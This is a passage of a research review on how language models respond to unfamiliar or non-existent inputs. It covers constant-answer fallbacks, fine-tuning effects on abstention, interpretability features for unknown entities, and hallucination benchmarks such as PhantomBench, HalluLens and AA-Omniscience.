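| Number of examples | 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 other nonce nouns, each labelled as a tool or an animal | Answers after a few examples predict the answers after more, and the order of the examples makes no difference |
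| Task | A choice in both orders, a sentence to complete, and an iterated chain | The preference has the same direction and a similar size in every task |

The third row allows the most exact predictions. The formula from the shape-bias example works here too, if we write the prior as though the model had already seen *a* tools and *b* animals. After *n* examples, *k* of them tools, it should answer "tool" with probability

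P(tool) = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the model answers "tool" 60% of the time with no examples, and 70% after one example of a tool. Solving for the two unknowns gives *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 1.2. The formula predicts 45% after one animal, 83% after four tools, and 54% after two of each, in any order. If the model answers "tool" 80% of the time when the two tools come last and 30% when the two animals come last, this kind of prior cannot explain its answers. A learner that discounts older examples might fit better.

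Researchers should first run the analysis on three simulated learners: one with a known prior, one that copies the last example, and one that always picks the first option. If the results don't distinguish these learners, the analysis can't be used to interpret a language model's answers. For the iterated chain, half the runs should start from "tool" and half from "animal", with a new nonce word at each step so that the model can't recognise the item.

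To test whether the prior carries over to real words, the researcher could take rare nouns, half naming tools and half naming animals, and keep those the model cannot define. If the 60% measured with nonce words also holds for these nouns, the model should mistake animals for tools more often than the reverse. If both mistakes are equally common in a large enough sample, the preference for tools is probably specific to invented words, and we shouldn't use it to predict how the model will interpret rare real ones.

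## What models fall back on when they do not recognise an input

A preference for "tool" that appears only with invented nouns could be a fallback, an answer the model gives about any noun it does not recognise. Researchers have studied such fallbacks mostly with unfamiliar photographs and obscure trivia, rarely with nonce words. Their experiments suggest that training can lead a model either to guess or to admit that it does not know.

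### The best constant answer

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, and often to be confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, a network's predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer. This was often close to the answer that would have done best in training if the network had been forced to ignore its input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

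f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right answer to example *i*, and L is the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, which training is designed to reduce. The inputs do not appear in the formula. For an ordinary classifier, f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, f* is 70% cat and 30% dog. For a network trained with squared-error loss to predict a number, f* is the average of the training answers.

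The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on less familiar inputs.

| Dataset | Training inputs | Less familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs in ten classes | Corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome | Product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
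| BREEDS non-living-26 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| UTKFace | Faces | Blurred faces |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from some countries | Skin images from other countries |
| Amazon | Product reviews | Reviews by other users |

Unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a simple classifier could be trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions generally came to f*. This held for three kinds of loss and two kinds of network, including Transformers.

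The evidence for text is weaker than for images. Only one dataset contained text, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had classified wrongly. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so these predictions might have been closer to the constant anyway.

### Why unfamiliar inputs lead to a constant

Each layer of a network multiplies the representation it receives, φ(x), by a matrix of weights W, then adds a set of constants *b* that do not depend on the input. If σ is the layer's activation function and *g* stands for all the later layers, then

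output = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b))

Kang and colleagues found that the trained weights responded mainly to a limited range of patterns that training inputs contained and unfamiliar inputs often lacked. Wφ(x) was therefore smaller for unfamiliar inputs, and it shrank further in later layers. If it shrinks to zero, the output is g(σ(b)) for every input. They computed this output for several networks and found that it closely matched f*. They also proved that representations can shrink like this in a simplified network, but they can't yet say exactly when it will happen in practice.

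They found two exceptions. One was adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier fail. Altered images of handwritten digits produced larger representations than the originals, and predictions further from the constant. The alterations may have pushed the images towards patterns that the weights respond to.

The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

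A nonce word could be a similar case, since a model may respond to its resemblance to a real word, as "drasket" resembles "basket". We therefore can't assume that a model's answer about a nonce word is the constant answer it falls back on when it doesn't recognise an input.

### When the best constant answer is to abstain

What a network learns to predict partly determines whether it falls back on a guess. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a system could classify an image or abstain. It scored +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

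They trained one network to predict the score for each possible action, and the system then took the action with the highest predicted score. With ten equally common classes, someone who names a class without looking at the image is right a tenth of the time. The best constant prediction for each class is therefore

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −4) = −3.5

The prediction for abstaining is 0. As an image becomes less familiar, the predictions approach these values, and the system abstains.

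For an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, "abstain" is never the correct label because every training image has a correct class, so the best constant answer never includes it. In tests on four datasets, the ordinary classifier and the score-predicting system scored similarly on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, the ordinary classifier almost never abstained, while the score-predicting system abstained more often and scored higher.

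The score-predicting network was not trained to detect unfamiliar images. It abstained on them because abstaining was the best choice without any information about the image. With different training data, the same scores could make it guess. If 90% of the training images showed cars, the constant prediction for "car" would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the system would label unfamiliar images as cars.

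### Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining before anyone fine-tunes it, so its fallback need not reflect the average fine-tuning answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it reflects only the answers to fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to the pretrained model:

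P* = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summing over the unfamiliar examples

Here P is a probability distribution over answers, and sᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for example *i*.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a question about who directed an obscure film, with the correct name as the target answer. If the model learned nothing about the film in pretraining, it has no good way to work out the name from the question. It can still reduce its loss by learning to answer such questions with a plausible name. If the target answer is "I don't know", it can learn to say that instead.

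The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the pretrained model answered it. For a trivia question, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned several copies of the model, changing only the target answers.

| Questions | Target answers | What the model did as questions became less familiar |
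|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Approached 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | Only B and C for unfamiliar questions, all four letters for familiar ones | Approached 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA | The right answer to every question | Gave more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Said "I don't know" more often |
| TriviaQA | As many "I don't know" targets, but not tied to familiarity | Did not change how often it said "I don't know" |

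The models in the last two rows were trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only one learned to use them when it couldn't answer the question. The training examples therefore have to pair "I don't know" with questions that the particular model being trained can't answer.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scored (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × −3) = −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more when there was no penalty for it.

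The researchers also applied the idea to reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model that gives high scores to unfamiliar claims can train the language model to invent things. They trained a more cautious reward model on examples in which unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores. When language models summarised books and films, 80% of the statements were true with the cautious reward model, compared with 54% with an ordinary one and 45% after supervised fine-tuning alone. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old American puppet show, the model given only supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog called Sam. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

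These experiments are strong because the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in how the researchers trained them on unfamiliar examples. But each copy learned a single task, and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds of examples, and its fallback may vary with the kind of question. Kang and colleagues also say that their account does not cover partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

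They did not test nonce words either. The account may extend to them, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat non-existent concepts much as they treat rare ones. If so, a model's preference for calling a "drasket" a tool could come from the answers to a few unfamiliar fine-tuning questions rather than from anything it learned about nouns in pretraining.

### Later fine-tuning studies

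Later work mostly examines a related problem, in which models make mistakes about facts they already knew. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises findings that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and may make more of these mistakes once they have learned them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) studies this effect in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Some copies are fine-tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and others only on known facts, and all are then tested on other facts that the pretrained model knew well. This test does not measure whether models invent answers to unfamiliar questions, so it neither confirms nor refutes the idea of a constant fallback.

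*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each fine-tuning example by how well the model already knows the answer. The resulting models were about as accurate as normally fine-tuned ones and better at expressing uncertainty about questions they could not answer. We would expect this if unfamiliar examples teach models to guess, but the method does not directly test whether the guesses resemble the answers in those examples.

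*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation usually reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If this is right, most models should guess when they do not recognise an input, unless their developers take steps to prevent it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers examine a model's internal representations to find out whether it has detected that an input is unfamiliar, because its answers alone do not show this. These representations are vectors, with 2,048 numbers per token in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. One sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B has a dictionary of 32,768 features and uses only 50 of them for each token.

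For a representation *x*, the autoencoder first computes how active each feature is, then uses those activities *a* to reconstruct *x*:

a = f(x × W₁ + b₁)

x ≈ a × W₂ + b₂

In one common design, the function *f* sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. Each row of W₂ is the direction *d* for one feature.

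Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation. To check it, they can *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction d, scaled by α, to the representation x and seeing how the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. For each autoencoder feature, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names.

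Some features in the middle layers separated the two groups for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Joordan" is only one letter away from a famous name, so a close resemblance in spelling evidently did not keep the second feature from activating, at least in this case.

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, and preventing it from using that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

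The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the representations. The experiments therefore show what these features can do, but not how much they influence ordinary answers.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible reason why unknown names yield no facts. Components called attention heads normally copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and some of these heads paid less attention to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to famous names. As with the shrinking representations in image classifiers, less information about the input reaches the output. But in Gemma, unfamiliar names also activate a feature, rather than only weakening the signal.

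The model made poor use of this information when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a given name, leaning towards "yes" even for unknown names. Similarly, models can choose between "a" and "an" without reliably reporting the sound they rely on.

### A default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features that lead the model to say it lacks the information are active by default. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal. The invented-sounding name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

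The mechanism can also fail without interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the refusal, so Claude makes something up. In a model that works this way, a nonce word should be less likely to produce an invented answer than a half-familiar name is. However, Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

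### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that other models lean towards answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on unanswerable questions rather than nonce words. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that did not contain the answer.

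Using the scores that each model gives to possible first tokens, the researchers subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an admission of ignorance from the highest score of any other token:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that distinguished them from answerable ones. But the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

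Each part of the model adds to or subtracts from the margin. To find the parts that mattered, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They also pushed all the gates towards open and then towards closed. The parts whose gates resisted formed the circuit, typically about 5% of the model.

Contributions in favour of answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even for questions the model eventually declined to answer. Contributions in favour of abstaining came mostly in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Multiplying the strength of the abstaining parts by up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it also made them decline more questions that they should have answered.

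One result fits this account badly. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. They explain that these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That is plausible, but it would make "commitment-promoting" a misleading name for them. The early build-up may also partly reflect a general preference for common ways to start a sentence, because every token that does not begin an admission of ignorance counts as answering.

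There is stronger evidence that the models fail to use information they have. A small classifier using the circuit's contributions made the correct decision about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A similar classifier using randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit also scored 69%.

### Answering as the default in Qwen3-1.7B

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked small models 784 factual questions, 296 about facts from before the models' training cutoff and 488 about later ones. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147.

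All 147 refusals were on questions about later facts, and nearly all began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model never declined a question about earlier facts, though it got 156 of them wrong. It therefore seems to have refused because the questions contained recent dates, not because it didn't know the answers. A nonce word contains no date, so we might expect this model to make up a meaning for it, although Kazei did not test this.

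Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature corresponded to the word "As" at the start of a refusal. Kazei tested 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, and strengthening this feature made it begin with a refusal phrase on all of them. But only about a third of the full replies were refusals, because the model often wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words had the same effect.

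Pushing the model away from refusing turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. The model had therefore mostly refused questions it could not answer.

No comparable feature marked the wrong answers. Kazei concludes that answering is the default in Qwen3-1.7B and refusing is the exception, the reverse of what researchers had reported for Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The failure to find such a feature is weak evidence for this, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's representations. The 156 wrong answers without a refusal are better evidence.

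### Does post-training set the default?

These studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they use "default" differently. Anthropic uses it for a refusal that happens unless something suppresses it. Nguyen and colleagues describe an early build-up towards answering, which could also occur in a model that usually ends up refusing. Kazei judges the default largely by how often a model refuses.

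The case for a default refusal in Gemma 2 is also weaker than Kazei suggests. Ferrando and colleagues showed that an "unknown" feature can cause refusals, but the same could be true of a model that answers by default and declines only when this feature is active. In Kazei's tests, Gemma 2 2B refused more often than Qwen3-1.7B but less often than Llama 3.2 3B. Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only model here with direct evidence that refusal is the default.

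Kazei attributes the models' different refusal rates to post-training. The three small models were about equally accurate, at 30–32%, but Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about later facts that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 37% for Qwen. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama declined 63% and Qwen 2%. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a post-training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. According to Kazei, the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from Google's Gemma 2 report according to which the model's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage refusals, which would fit Gemma's position between Llama and Qwen.

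The comparison can't establish the cause, because the three models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, as Kazei acknowledges. The Llama 2 experiments provide better evidence, because changing only the target answers or rewards for unfamiliar questions made the model abstain instead of guessing.

Pretraining still seems to contribute. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training determines how it responds to each.

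To test this explanation, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on unfamiliar questions, one with the right answers and the other with "I don't know", and compare their circuits. If the explanation is right, both copies should have similar features for unknown names, but only the second should have a strong link from those features to refusal. Adding nonce words to the test questions would also show whether a fallback learned from obscure facts extends to words that do not exist.

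## How often models invent facts about things that do not exist

Any details a model gives about a film that does not exist must be invented, so researchers do not have to check them against the facts, as they would for an obscure real film. *PhantomBench*, which Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen released in June 2026 and later revised, uses this approach to test 23 models on 62,411 non-existent concepts.

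### How PhantomBench makes and scores its questions

Most of the concepts are new combinations of real words, not nonce words. They include 36,901 technical terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. To make a term, Jung and Gonen took a real one and replaced half of its words with words from other terms or with blended words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" combines "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make a name, they attached a rarer word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

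They then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. Some of the rest may still be real. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for 2,260 of them and classified 104 (4.6%) as real, but excluding those hardly changed the results.

The models answered in free text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was an abstention. Abstentions included "I don't know", suggestions that the word might be a typo, requests for context, and clearly hedged guesses based on the parts of the word. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that are not abstentions. Four people also labelled 120 answers, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

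### Questions that presuppose existence

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all the concepts. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether a concept exists, about 22% for dates, about 29% for places, and 33.4% for what a concept means.

These averages depend heavily on Gemma 3 12B, which had a rate of 73.3% over all four kinds of question, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma 3, the averages for questions about existence and meaning would be about 10% and 23%.

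A model asked "Does this term exist?" can reject a made-up term by answering "no". But "What does this term mean?" presupposes that the term has a meaning, so the model has to challenge that premise instead of answering the question. Models trained to be helpful may be less likely to do that.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because "When did this term first emerge?" presupposes existence too. Llama 3.1 8B gave an unhedged answer to only 1.4% of date questions, compared with 10% of existence questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers. A model can build a definition of "pericline circuit" from its two words, but neither word suggests a date. The scoring may also lower the rate for date questions, because a reply that a term "is not something that began at a particular time" counts as an abstention even though it treats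 the term as real.

More models answered questions about a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. The table gives some of their hallucination rates, in percent.

| Model | Terms: exists? | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Names: exists? | Names: meaning | Names: date | Names: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
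| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |

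Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash rejected more than 90% of the concepts when asked whether they exist, but explained the meaning of 37% and 42% of the terms, respectively. The newer model, 3.6 Flash, did worse in seven of the eight columns.

### Size, reasoning and specialised training

The Qwen 3 models generally abstained more as they got larger, up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse in every column. Llama 3.3 70B also invented facts more often than Llama 3.1 8B on most questions.

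The Llama comparison mixes size with version, though. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about non-existent animals, medicines, businesses and other things. Llama 3.3 70B treated 41% of these as real, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the lowest rate, at 7%. Size alone therefore predicts the rate poorly, and changes between versions seem to matter at least as much.

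The two reasoning models in the table had some of the highest rates on every question except existence. *PhantomBench* can't show that reasoning training caused this, because it did not include the same models without that training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for two other models, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as those that rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or have no known answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

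The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes models invent more. Kirichenko and colleagues found that allowing one model more reasoning tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Jung and Gonen found the opposite with GPT-OSS 20B, whose rate of invention on place questions about terms fell from 73% to 44% when they switched from low to medium reasoning. But at medium reasoning the model finished only 25% of its answers before it reached the token limit, and the 44% covers only those. If it tended to run out of tokens on the most confusing concepts, the improvement may not be real.

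Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B had a hallucination rate of 47% on non-existent medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and SaulLM, a legal model, also did worse than Mistral on legal terms (90% against 64%). A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a model trained on its field will identify made-up terms as fake.

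### Errors in abstentions, and silent substitution

An abstention can still contain invented facts. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, but then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. That is 17% of the abstentions checked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 28%. The hallucination rate does not include these errors, so it understates how often models invent information.

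It also counts some answers that may be true. In *silent substitution*, a model's answer describes a similar concept without noting the change. For example, when asked about "deathinducing excitation", one model described the real "death-inducing signaling complex". The description may have been accurate, but the user could easily think it explained the original term. If the answer had made the substitution clear, it would have counted as an abstention.

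Nobody knows how often models switch to a different concept. Jung and Gonen could not reliably identify such answers automatically. On the smaller set, 3,656 of the answers counted as hallucinations did not contain the exact concept in the question. The researchers examined the half in which the model had used a very similar form, mainly to find out whether some of their concepts were just misspellings of real ones. In 327 answers, the similar form appeared in Dolma. Even if all of these should have counted as abstentions, the average hallucination rate would fall by less than half a percentage point, so misspellings are a minor problem for the benchmark.

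### Do the results carry over to rare concepts?

People seldom ask about things that do not exist but often ask about rare ones, so Jung and Gonen also put the same questions to eight models about real concepts, some common (at least 500 occurrences in Dolma) and others rare (at most 15). They measured how often each model abstained on four kinds of question about two kinds of concept (terms and names), which gave 64 abstention rates each for non-existent, rare and common concepts.

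Abstention rates for non-existent concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts and at 0.306 with those for common ones. They account for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and 9% on common ones. Many models rarely abstained on common concepts, which left less variation to predict and may explain part of the difference.

The models also abstained in similar ways when asked about non-existent and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for context, and measured how much the proportions differed on a scale from 0 to 1. The median difference was 0.09 between non-existent and rare concepts, and 0.43 between non-existent and common ones. With common concepts, models more often replied that the question did not apply, for instance because the concept had no particular date.

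These results support using non-existent concepts to estimate how readily a model will answer questions about rare ones, but they do not show how often those answers will be wrong. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions about non-existent concepts and 60 of 100 about rare ones, abstaining on 40 in each set. All 60 answers about non-existent concepts must be invented, but 50 of the 60 about rare concepts could be correct.

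The results may also not apply to nonce words like "drasket", because a term like "levamisole dermatitis" is made of real words that a model can already know. The closest items in *PhantomBench* are 302 made-up medical terms such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". When asked what these meant, the six open models hallucinated 22% of the time on average, compared with 36% to 47% for the other four groups of terms. All six models had their lowest rate on this group. A single invented word may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar, or it may be harder to make up a definition without familiar words to build on. In either case, the overall figure for terms probably overstates how often these models would define a true nonce word.

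Models invented facts slightly more often about made-up concepts that looked more plausible. The correlation between a concept's hallucination rate and its similarity to the real concept it came from was 0.21.

### Selectivity

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. A good model is *selective*, abstaining on unknown or non-existent things while still answering questions about known ones. Most models in *PhantomBench* abstained more on non-existent concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on non-existent concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than other models on common ones, so their low hallucination rates may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

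Bang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. Alongside the questions about non-existent things, they asked 5,000 short questions about facts from Wikipedia.

| Model | Treated a non-existent thing as real | Declined a question about a real fact | Answered a question about a real fact correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 19% |
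| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% | 24% |

The two models that were best at rejecting non-existent things declined most of the questions about real facts. GPT-4o answered far more of those questions correctly, but it also accepted 42% of the non-existent things as real. A model can be cautious on one test but not the other, as Claude 3 Sonnet was.

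Bang and colleagues call the refusals in the third column false because the models were presumably trained on Wikipedia. That standard is too strict for small models, which can't retain everything in their training data. If Llama 3.1 8B could not have answered a question correctly, refusing was the right response. A fairer test of selectivity would use questions that the particular model answers correctly when it has to answer.

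### AA-Omniscience and real facts

The most recent figures for leading models come from a test that uses only real facts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, generated 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics such as law, medicine and software. The models had no web access or other tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", but calculates it differently:

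rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the test, reported in September 2026 that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not comparable with these. On the revised test, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

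Models that invent facts less often do not necessarily know more. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate of invention, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers (79%), and according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second, but neither has one of the three lowest rates.

Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a model with a higher rate can make fewer mistakes than one with a lower rate. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 10 / 20, or 50%. Another gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong, and declines 64. Its rate is 16 / 80, or 20%, although it gave more wrong answers.

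### Why the rates are not interchangeable

| Test | Questions about | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomBench | Non-existent terms and names | Answers that are not abstentions | All questions |
| HalluLens | Non-existent things of several kinds | Answers that treat the thing as real | All questions |
| AbstentionBench | Questions with no definite answer | Abstentions, so higher is better | Questions that call for abstention |
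| AA-Omniscience | Difficult real facts | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly |

A rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Carbon would define 4% of the non-existent terms in *PhantomBench*, which has not tested any Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude model. Telling models to answer only if they are confident probably also lowers the AA-Omniscience rates. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more when a system prompt described when to abstain. The questions in *PhantomBench* don't include advice on when to abstain.

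Even the two tests that use non-existent things give very different rates. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 49% of the non-existent things in *HalluLens* but had a hallucination rate of 9% in PhantomBench. Of the four models run on both full tests, Llama 3.1 8B did best and Mistral 7B did worst on each, but Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B swapped second and third place.

The choice of items also matters within a single test. Bang and colleagues made some names by recombining parts of real species and medicine names, as in "Penapis lusitanica", and had language models invent others for businesses, events and products. All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the others. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% of the recombined names and 10% of the others. A single figure for how often a model invents facts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items and questions were used.

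### The effect of web search

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped models abstain when asked about non-existent concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure the effect, but their check on whether the concepts were real gives a rough idea of its size. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that 4.6% of the concepts in the smaller set existed when it used web search, while its hallucination rate on existence questions about the same set was about 7% without search. The comparison is not controlled, and some of the 4.6% may exist. It also does not cover questions of meaning, where models did much worse and search could help more.

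Search is likely to help less with rare concepts than with non-existent ones. A search for a rare disease may return a few pages that mention it without explaining it, and the model could fill in the rest. Jung and Gonen also expect problems in languages other than English, where a search may find nothing about a real concept and lead the model to reject it. Privacy or safety concerns prevent some hospitals and security agencies from allowing searches, so their models have to recognise unfamiliar terms without searching.

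## When a model should answer and when it should abstain

A model that cannot search must respond to an unfamiliar term using only what it has already learned. Whether it should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Some requests about nonce words, however, have no wrong answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer is worth *b* points to the user, a wrong one costs *c* points, and abstaining scores zero. If the model would be right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

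p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if

p > c / (b + c)

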